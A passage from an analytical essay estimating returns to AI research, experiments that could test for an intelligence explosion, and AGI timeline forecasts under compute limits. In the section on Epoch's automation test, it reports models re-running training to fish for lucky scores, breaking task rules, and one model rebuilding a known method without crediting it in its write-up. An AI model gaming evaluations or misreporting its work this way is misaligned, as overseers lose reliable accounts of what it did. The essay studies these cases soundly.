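Ho and Besiroglu's team estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. With Ho and Whitfill's other inputs held fixed, r ranges from 0.33 to 3.6 across that interval, almost the same range that Davidson and Houlden used in their simulation.

Most later estimates are higher. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that software has improved about 4.5-fold a year overall, though probably less than 3-fold if we count only how well models predict text. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho lists several estimates, including one of his own from 2025 that gives 6-fold a year by its main method and 20-fold by another. His best guess is now 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

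*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a much higher figure. It measures how fast the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls after the first model reaches that level. A critic replied that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Later models can easily be more efficient than those two without improving on the best methods of the time, so the 60-fold rate is a poor guide to what new research achieves.

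The low-end estimate comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach calculates that the contest's methods imply a gain of about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, with data and model size held fixed. Including better data and better use of data raises this to about 2.2-fold. Some of the contest's tricks are unlikely to work on larger models, which would make even these figures too high for frontier AI.

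The table shows what r would be if OpenAI's software had improved at each of these rates, with its other inputs unchanged.

| Basis for the rate | Yearly improvement | r | r with chips fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT, data and size fixed | 1.6-fold | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| NanoGPT, with gains from data | 2.2-fold | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Ho and Whitfill's assumption | 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* | 4.5-fold | 1.31 | 0.43 |
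| Ho's 2025 estimate, main method | 6-fold | 1.56 | 0.51 |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| Catch-up estimate | 60-fold | 3.56 | 1.17 |

The first two rows show only what a slower rate would mean for OpenAI. To find the returns in the speedrun, we would have to compare its progress with the effort of its contributors. METR (2026) estimates that people spent an average of about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. We can't calculate r from this average, because r depends on whether later improvements cost more than earlier ones. If the cost had been the same throughout, each doubling of speed would have cost about $175,000. The fifth doubling would then have raised total spending by only a quarter, which implies an r of about 3 at that point. If costs had risen steeply, the same average would be consistent with an r below 1.

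The recent estimates share a weakness that may also affect the older ones. Ho modelled software quality as depending only on the date, as though every company had equally good methods. Whitfill argues that this can make the estimated growth rate much too high or too low, and Ho accepts that the true rate could be as little as a ninth of his estimate.

### Gains from data and from scale

A 10-fold improvement every year would have made training about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that better algorithms explain a gain that large, since the two models are built in fairly similar ways. He suspects that most of it came from better data. Steven Byrnes similarly objects in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the usual estimates count data, distillation and one-off optimisations as algorithmic progress.

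Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, is a clear example. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took about 3% as much computing power to train. This is a gain of more than thirtyfold only if we ignore the computing power used to train the larger model. Ho and Whitfill's inputs also leave out the large sums companies spend on data from human experts. This spending has probably risen fast, so including it would lower r. It is less clear whether data would hold back automated research. AI systems can filter data and write new practice problems for other models, so gains from data don't rule out an explosion.

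Gundlach attributes less of the improvement to data quality than Ho does. He points out that OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, which wastes computing power. Better use of a larger dataset, rather than better text, could explain much of the later improvement. He thinks better data may matter more for specialised tests, such as those in advanced mathematics.

Other gains depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A company that trained ever larger transformers would therefore seem to make algorithmic progress relative to the LSTM, even if its researchers discovered nothing new.

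Gundlach's team extrapolated to the largest training runs of recent years and estimated a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold over the old methods. Most of the gain came from switching to transformers and better balancing model size and training data. According to MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the innovations the team tested had small effects that did not grow with scale, and together they improved efficiency less than tenfold.

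This makes r too high for predicting an explosion with fixed chips, because the part of measured progress that came from scaling up would stop. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, adds that the improvements that matter most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. The size of the effect is uncertain because Gundlach's team ran experiments of up to about 10<sup>18</sup> operations and extrapolated to 10<sup>23</sup>, and the advantage of transformers may not keep growing at the same pace over that range.

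### Far beyond the data

Even a perfect estimate of r for the past few years might not hold after automation. At the rate Ho and Whitfill use, OpenAI's staff grew roughly 13-fold in three years. Automation could multiply research labour by thousands or millions in a similar time, and their estimate assumes the same exponents apply throughout.

Extrapolated estimates of r are too high if crowding or slow experiments hold back a very large AI workforce, and too low if cleverer researchers add more than extra copies do. Ho and Whitfill note that the returns to intelligence might be extremely high. They add that if researchers measured progress in intelligence instead of efficiency, progress would look slower and r would be lower.

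### Which side of 1

If we accept Ho's best guess and 80% interval for software progress, assume the yearly growth rate is normally distributed, and keep Ho and Whitfill's other inputs, the chance that r is above 1 is 82%. With chips fixed, it falls to 17%. Neither figure is a full probability of an explosion, because both reflect uncertainty about only one input. But the same estimate of past progress makes an r above 1 likely or unlikely depending on whether research needs more chips.

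The best data on what AI companies do therefore suggest that returns are probably above 1 while computing power keeps growing, and probably below 1 for software alone. The conclusion about software alone depends on the Cobb-Douglas correction, which is too severe according to one of the two estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and too mild according to the other. After reviewing the evidence, Ho now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before, but still too likely to dismiss.

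The estimates give even less support to the claim that r is far from 1. The calculation with fixed chips gives a 30% chance that r is between 0.8 and 1.25, and the Stockfish estimate of 0.83 is in that range. We would learn more from new experiments on how progress depends on labour and chips than from another estimate based on the same records of staff, papers and spending.

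## Experiments and measurements that could settle the question

We could test whether software research can sustain an explosion by timing each doubling of software efficiency while AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In the standard model, the doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below.

How soon the difference shows depends on how far r is from 1. The table gives the length of the sixth doubling if the first takes one unit of time. The last column uses the low value of λ that Davidson and Houlden prefer.

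| r | Sixth doubling, λ = 1 | Sixth doubling, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.47 | 1.12 |
| 1.1 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

With λ at 1, the time per doubling grows by 47% over five doublings if r is 0.9 and shrinks by 27% if r is 1.1. This difference is hard to detect because estimates of software efficiency are rough. If each measured doubling time has an error of about 30%, six doublings that fitted r = 1.1 perfectly would favour it over 0.9 by odds of only about 7 to 1. With λ at 0.3, the odds would be 1.2 to 1.

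Values far from the threshold are much easier to tell apart. Even with the low λ, the same six measurements would distinguish an r of 2 from an r of 0.5 with odds of more than 10,000 to 1. So anyone who believes r is far from 1 should expect a clear answer soon after full automation. A long run of ambiguous results would count against the premise that r is unlikely to be near the threshold.

Nobody can run this test yet, because people still direct the research and companies keep buying chips. The chip purchases alone can hide a fizzle. Suppose AI did all the research, r was 0.9 and software was improving threefold a year. Growing the stock of chips by 13% a year would then add enough AI labour to cancel the slowdown. Spending on computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic is growing far faster than that.

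### Experiments on data, scale and budgets

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have got most of what they can from existing records, and that controlled experiments are now the best way to learn more. One experiment they propose would separate the effects of data and algorithms by training four models with the same computing power, one for each combination of old or new methods and old or new data. If the new data brought most of the gain, they would think an explosion less likely. Gundlach's analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun made a similar comparison on a small scale, estimating the yearly gain with and without better data.

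Experiments could test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If most do, researchers can search for better methods with little compute, and a shortage of chips matters less. Gundlach's team tested this for the transformer and the older LSTM, but their largest runs used ten billion times fewer operations than Davidson and Houlden assume for training the first AI that can automate AI research.

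Their proposal to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets would test the threshold most directly. In the Cobb-Douglas model, ten times the computing power multiplies research effort by 10<sup>γ</sup>. If researchers with the larger budget made progress 4.7 times as fast, γ would be 0.67, and an explosion with fixed chips would need an r above 3. If they made progress only twice as fast, γ would be 0.3, and r would need to exceed only about 1.4. Testing three or more budget sizes would also show whether computing power matters more as it gets scarcer, as an elasticity of substitution below 1 implies. No company appears to have published such a trial.

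People in the trial would probably adapt to it in ways that spoil the comparison. METR (2026) found this in a study that randomized whether software developers could use AI on each task. One developer admitted to holding back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Researchers with small budgets might likewise save their most expensive ideas until the trial was over.

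Computing power also moves to other uses when somebody restricts it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes the effect of new security rules that the company imposed in August on work with its Astra model. In the following week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A fair trial would have to prevent this kind of shift to other models.

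The experiments are also expensive, because testing a method at the scale of the largest models takes a training run of that size, which few organisations can afford. Ho and Whitfill concede this and doubt that experiments alone will settle the matter. One reader of their proposal also questioned its relevance, and suggested studying what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for so much data or its difficulty in learning on the job. That would help to forecast when AI takes over the research, but would not show whether ideas then get harder to find faster than AI labour grows.

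Automated researchers may be better subjects than people. A developer can start identical copies with different budgets, and the copies have no careers to protect. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun without internet access. The starting program needed 3,290 training steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, though no run produced a fundamentally new method. But going from 3,290 to 2,600 steps is only a third of a doubling, so this version of the task cannot show whether successive doublings get longer or shorter.

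### How much of the research AI can do

The companies' figures mostly measure the degree of automation. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, put the median researcher's daily use at $2,400. The increase fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

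These are measures of input, and a day of agent work may be worth much more or much less than a day of human work. Success rates are more informative. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the work on inference code, the software that runs finished models.

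Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not match how much agents have improved. It understates the improvement if researchers now assign harder tasks, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks agents do well.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme developed by Epoch AI and introduced by Ho (2026) in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*. The scheme divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Use of the agents grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of that use. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI warns that the work agents can't do will increasingly determine the pace of research, and that computing power may too.

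*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can do a whole research project alone. Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked for a new way to improve a language model after its main training. The models had no internet access and had to do everything from the first idea to the final write-up. The standard for comparison was SDPO, a technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

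On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for the fact that the method slowed training and excluding improvements that broke the rules of the task. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

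Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, fell short of the SDPO paper's result even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't mention it in the write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. So the idea was hard to carry out as well as to come up with.

*Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a study by Kirgis and colleagues that reached a similar result by a different method. They gave agents six days and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The causes included poor judgement of what merits publication and a failure to abandon unpromising lines of work.

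The samples are tiny, with one invention in one study and two papers in the other, and Owen and Bye stress how fast the models are improving. Still, both studies suggest that AI could not run AI research alone in 2026, so the conditions for the clean test were some way off. Neither result is evidence about r, because a model that fails to reproduce SDPO today could precede either an explosion or a fizzle.

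### How fast models are improving

The most thorough study of the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

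*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the attribution is right, this is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop is already working. But outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the basis for the 80% estimate.

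The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, fits the same scores with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. One larger model could produce such a jump without any feedback.

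In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. On these lines, log perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

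A hyperbolic process would produce a bend like this, but so would several ordinary ones. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining, the main stage of training, for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and had plenty of unused computing power for larger runs. If two years of delayed gains arrive together with the next eight months' worth, 32 months of progress appear in eight, so progress looks four times as fast even though nobody is doing research any faster.

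The dates favour this explanation for the start of the bend in February 2026. The models behind it used research from the preceding months, and OpenAI's agents did not work as many hours as its human researchers until June. AI may well have contributed more to the later part of the steep line, but the published figures can't separate that contribution from the effect of larger training runs.

There are also doubts about perplexity as a measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a possible distortion from a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, and Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. Perplexity also doesn't measure anything that models learn after pretraining. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly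 the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a safety limit on it.

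Broader measures do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Until somebody confirms it, a sevenfold acceleration in loss is poor evidence that anything else has accelerated as much.

### From faster progress to returns

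To estimate r from an acceleration, a forecaster also needs to know how much the research input grew. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate that growth. If AI doubled the overall pace of progress while computing power grew as before, software progress must have more than doubled its pace, because it is only part of the total. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. If labour and computing power matter equally in research, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's rough guess for the current labour speedup is 10 times.

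Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close. But the agreement depends on weighting labour and computing power equally. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, as the companies' spending suggests, labour must speed up by the cube of the factor, or 8 to 27 times, before any allowance for harder ideas. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) derives only a lower bound from this, that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

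Cotra's point about easy ideas suggests a test. Suppose AI gives researchers a single boost that doubles the pace of software progress, and other inputs keep growing as before. With β at 1 and software previously improving threefold a year, the standard model implies that the pace falls to 1.4 times its original level after six months and 1.2 times after a year. If the pace stays doubled for longer than the model predicts, AI's help must still be growing.

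That would be important to know, but it would not show that r is above 1. AI's help can grow just because AI takes over more of the tasks. Once no tasks are left to take over, what happens next depends on returns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against a very low r, but if r were 0.9, diminishing returns would be too weak to notice while automation and the supply of chips were both increasing.

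A company could narrow the range by publishing its inputs alongside its progress. With the figures Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, keeping software progress at twice its old rate would require research labour to grow about 75-fold a year instead of 2.3-fold. If progress stayed at that doubled rate while effective labour grew much more slowly than 75-fold a year, r would have to be higher than their estimate of 0.96. The monthly doubling in OpenAI's use of agents amounts to about 4,000-fold growth a year, but nobody knows how much useful research an extra dollar of agent time buys.

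Fitting curves to the record of capabilities requires no data on inputs. Epoch AI compared several curves, including a hyperbola, by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. On the three measures on which progress had sped up, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started with a single jump and was two to three times as steep as the other.

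A change in how developers build models explains the record better than a smooth hyperbola. The evidence for this is weak, because the early years of a hyperbola look much like slower kinds of growth. METR points out that measures of output also lag, because an improvement shows up only once developers have built it into a model.

### How long a generation takes

Researchers need to measure generation time separately, because Ord's theorem allows a singularity only if the passes around the loop keep getting shorter. Generation time here is the time from the day one model starts helping with research to the day its successor does. Release dates are a poor substitute, since companies use models internally before they release them.

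The outside estimates are rough. *gw's Shortform* puts the largest training runs at three to four months, and guesses that five to six months separated OpenAI's pretraining run of about March 2026 from the one behind GPT-6.2. If the next two intervals were four months and then three, the loop would be speeding up. If they stayed near five, training time would probably be limiting how short the intervals can get.

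Companies would also have to publish the gain per generation, because growth can accelerate at a constant generation time if the gains keep rising. If generations got shorter and the gains shrank in proportion, the growth rate would stay the same.

The table shows what each observation would suggest. The compute bottleneck column covers the case in which a shortage of chips limits research, even if ideas are plentiful.

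| Observation | Explosive returns | Diminishing returns | Compute bottleneck | Does anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per software doubling, with full automation and fixed chips | Keeps falling | Keeps rising | Rises until more chips arrive | No, neither condition holds yet |
| Research needed for each new doubling | Less than twice the last | More than twice the last | Labour needed rises steeply unless experiments increase too | For chess engines, but not publicly for frontier AI |
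| Pace after a tenfold rise in AI researchers, with the same chips | Jumps, then keeps rising | Jumps, then falls back | Hardly changes | No published trial |
| Progress of teams with random compute budgets | Small gap between teams, if software alone is to explode | Any gap is possible | Large gap, which widens as budgets shrink | No published trial |
| Small-scale discoveries retested at large scale | Most still work, if software alone is to explode | Either result is possible | Many fail or need large runs to find | Only for fairly small runs |
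| Pace of progress after allowing for chips, staff and the share of work automated | Rises | Falls | Follows the supply of chips | In part, with much of the evidence redacted |
| Generation time | Keeps shrinking, or stays fixed while gains per generation grow | May shrink, but gains per generation fall | Stops shrinking at the length of a training run or key experiment | Only rough outside estimates |

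## Forecasts that AGI comes soon or much later

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can also favour the extremes, and the usual argument for them doesn't need a feedback loop:

1. AI progress comes mainly from rapid growth in computing power, spending and research staff.
2. That growth can't last much past 2030 unless AI brings in enormous revenue.
3. So AGI either arrives before the slowdown or takes a long time to arrive.

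Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in June 2024 in the *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, under the heading "this decade or bust". He had once thought it was a fallacy to put so much probability on AGI arriving this decade, as if the decade were special. He changed his mind when he decided that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over how much computing power AGI needs, rather than over years. He estimates that effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, will grow by more than ten orders of magnitude this decade, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade under Moore's law at its best. Several of the gains can happen only once, such as those from redesigning chips for AI or raising the budget for a computing cluster from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions.

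In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) puts growth in the computing power of the largest training systems at about 3.55-fold a year and growth in their cost at 2.35-fold. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, computing power would grow only as chips get cheaper, at about 1.4-fold a year. The computing power of training systems would grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but would take until about 2050 to grow 2,000-fold again.

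Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, also wrote in 2025 that AGI would come "this decade or bust", because its yearly probability "craters" after 2030. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), adds hiring as a limit. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and no field can recruit at that rate for long.

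### The yearly chance

Suppose AGI requires up to ten more tenfold increases in computing power, and each of the ten has a 10% chance of being the one that is enough. The chance of AGI in a given year is then 10% times the number of tenfold increases that year. On a logarithmic scale, 5-fold annual growth is 0.70 of a tenfold increase, and 1.4-fold growth is 0.15.

| Yearly growth in compute | Where the rate comes from | Tenfold rises a year | Chance of AGI per year |
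|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Recent growth of the largest training runs | 0.70 | 7.0% |
| 3.55-fold | Nesov's estimate for training systems | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| 2.5-fold | Growth in AI chips sold worldwide | 0.40 | 4.0% |
| 1.5-fold | 80,000 Hours' estimate if chip factories become the limit | 0.18 | 1.8% |
| 1.4-fold | Nesov's estimate once spending is flat | 0.15 | 1.5% |

If growth drops from 5-fold to 1.4-fold, the yearly chance falls nearly fivefold. The 10% figure cancels out, so it doesn't affect the size of the fall.

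If compute grows 5-fold a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, and 1.4-fold a year after that, the calculation gives a 28% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, 15% for the next ten years and 57% for later. This forecast has one peak, which lasts until the end of 2030, and a long tail. Its median is in early 2046, fifteen years after the peak ends. The three percentages seem to show a gap in the middle because the last group covers about forty years, but no year in that group is more likely than any year in the 2030s.

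The people who argue that AGI comes soon or much later mostly describe a distribution with a single peak. Patel calls AGI timelines "lognormal", and a lognormal distribution has one peak. He adds that by "bust" he really means only a lower probability per year. His even-odds date for an AI that learns on the job as well as a person is 2032, after that drop is supposed to begin. Aschenbrenner makes a claim about the most likely year, and he allows that people can reasonably disagree about the median.

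80,000 Hours very roughly gives 40% to transformative AI within a few years, 30% to a medium scenario that ends before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2029, the chance is about 12% a year until then and 5% a year during the medium scenario. The remaining 30% must cover all later decades, so the chance per year keeps falling, and transformative AI is much more likely to arrive in the early 2030s than in the 2040s.

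### What a second peak requires

If compute grows at a steady, slow rate after 2030, the yearly chance of AGI can rise again only if later tenfold increases in compute are more likely to be enough for AGI than the ones just before them. For example, a forecaster might believe that the compute needed for AGI follows a bell curve centred four tenfold increases ahead, with a standard deviation of two. The yearly chance then climbs to 11.6% in late 2030, drops to 2.4%, and rises slowly to 2.9% around 2039. This forecast has two peaks, but the second is too low to base a plan on.

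The more common reason to expect a second wave is that a later paradigm could produce AGI. 80,000 Hours says that advances as basic as deep learning or the transformer have come about once a decade. If AGI needs one more such advance, and they arrive at random at that average rate, the first year is the most likely arrival date and each later year is less likely than the one before. This lengthens the forecast's tail without adding a peak. If AGI needs two, one after the other, the most likely date is ten years from the start, because the second can't arrive until the first has.

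A forecaster can also be undecided between two theories that predict different dates. Suppose one theory puts AGI around 2030, with a standard deviation of a year and a half, and the other puts it around 2045, with a standard deviation of five years. If the forecaster thinks the theories are equally likely, the probability of AGI arriving peaks at 13% a year in 2030 and 4% a year in 2045, with a low of 0.6% between them. But few people who expect AGI in the 2040s would claim to know the date to within five years. If the standard deviation of the later theory is ten years instead, the low is 1.3% and the second peak is only 2%.

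### How long compute can keep growing

Spending on AI compute can't keep growing at its present rate until 2030. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Four more years of fourfold annual growth would bring this one company's spending to about $10 trillion a year, almost a tenth of today's world output.

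Anthropic's contracts suggest much slower growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) lists $900.9 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing. About $71 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, and another $381 billion by the end of 2030, or an average of $117 billion a year. These deals would roughly triple its spending. Anthropic will surely sign more, but it would need about 90 times as much to stay on the fourfold trend in 2030.

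The slowdown will probably come in stages, though, which affects the shape of the forecast. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, estimates that compute for the largest training runs was growing 4- to 5-fold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.3-fold. A frontier run used about 2.5% of that stock. At those rates, a single run would need every AI chip in the world between 2030 and 2032, so by then training compute can grow no faster than the stock. Sevilla and Edelman, both of Epoch AI, expected growth to slow to between 2.5- and 3-fold a year sooner than that, because companies don't want training runs to last longer than a few months.

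The next stage depends on chip factories. 80,000 Hours says that AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. After one more doubling, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds plants, which need machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. From 2029, the number of chips might grow by just 20% a year and their efficiency by 30%, so compute would grow by about half each year.

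If compute grows 5-fold a year for two years, 2.5-fold a year for the next four and 1.5-fold a year after that, the same calculation gives a 22% chance of AGI in 2027–2030 and another 22% in 2031–2040, so the chance per year falls more gradually.

So far, computing power has grown faster than one well-argued forecast implied. In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that long construction times would slow this growth. Renting chips takes almost no time, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory four or five. Each tenfold rise in scale would therefore add about a year of waiting, and a trillion-dollar cluster would slip from about 2030 to about 2035. OpenAI's stock of compute was then growing about 2.2-fold a year, but the company's president has since testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. A later Epoch AI analysis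 estimates that OpenAI's data centre capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year to the end of 2027, down slightly from threefold in 2023–2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. These figures don't yet show a sharp slowdown, but one shouldn't appear before about 2028.

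### Whether revenue can pay for it

The second premise makes an exception for enormous revenue, and revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. They calculate, "very naively", that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the world economy in about six years. Either revenue growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy.

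Growth showed some signs of slowing within 2026. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales grew by 18% in a quarter, a pace that would only double them in a year. Anthropic's revenue grew by 141% in the second quarter and 45% in the third, and Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, infers that it barely grew between July and September. Anthropic's annualized revenue then reached $81 billion at the end of October, up from a reported $65 billion at the end of July, which is a pace of 2.4-fold a year. Anthropic warns investors that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. Yet Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion in November, which would be a rebound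 from just over $40 billion in August.

These figures are annualised snapshots from different sources, and the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently, so a few months of them can't establish a trend. Growth is clearer over a longer period, with the combined figure rising about fivefold from the start of 2026 to roughly $150 billion late in the year.

Supporters of the argument don't always notice that strong revenue weakens it. You and Bye think that if the two companies pass $300 billion a year and AI then stops improving, AI will still become a trillion-dollar industry as more customers adopt the existing technology. An industry of that size could pay for new chip factories well into the 2030s without having built AGI. 80,000 Hours adds that TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in the last five years, and that trillions in AI revenue could greatly increase that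 investment.

### Software after the slowdown

The table of yearly chances counts only hardware. Better software also reduces the compute that AGI needs, and its effect on the argument depends on what happens to software progress when compute slows. Suppose software now improves 3-fold a year, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, and compute growth drops from 5-fold to 1.4-fold:

| Software progress after the slowdown | Tenfold rises a year, before and after | Fall in the yearly chance |
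|---|---|---|
| Continues at 3-fold | 1.18, then 0.62 | 1.9 times |
| Slows to half its rate | 1.18, then 0.38 | 3.1 times |
| Slows as much as compute | 1.18, then 0.25 | 4.8 times |
| Stops | 1.18, then 0.15 | 8 times |

Research needs compute for experiments, so the top row is too optimistic unless AI takes over the research and makes up for the shortage. The bottom row is too pessimistic, because even a fixed group of researchers and chips keeps producing improvements. In the standard model with β at 1, progress that starts at 3-fold a year takes 11 months to slow to half its initial rate once all inputs stop growing. A commenter on Nesov's essay guesses two or three years, partly because companies that stop expanding would learn to use what they have. They expect a slowdown in compute by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032. On either estimate, the yearly chance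 of AGI declines over several years, and some of the probability moves from the late 2020s and the far tail into the early 2030s.

Nesov also expected a stall because it was unclear in early 2025 whether training models to reason gave them new abilities or only brought out what they had already learned. Results since then favour new abilities. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that AI has solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. But it also says that this kind of training now uses most of the training compute, so its compute can no longer grow faster than the total, which makes that faster growth another one-time gain.

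### The case for several decades

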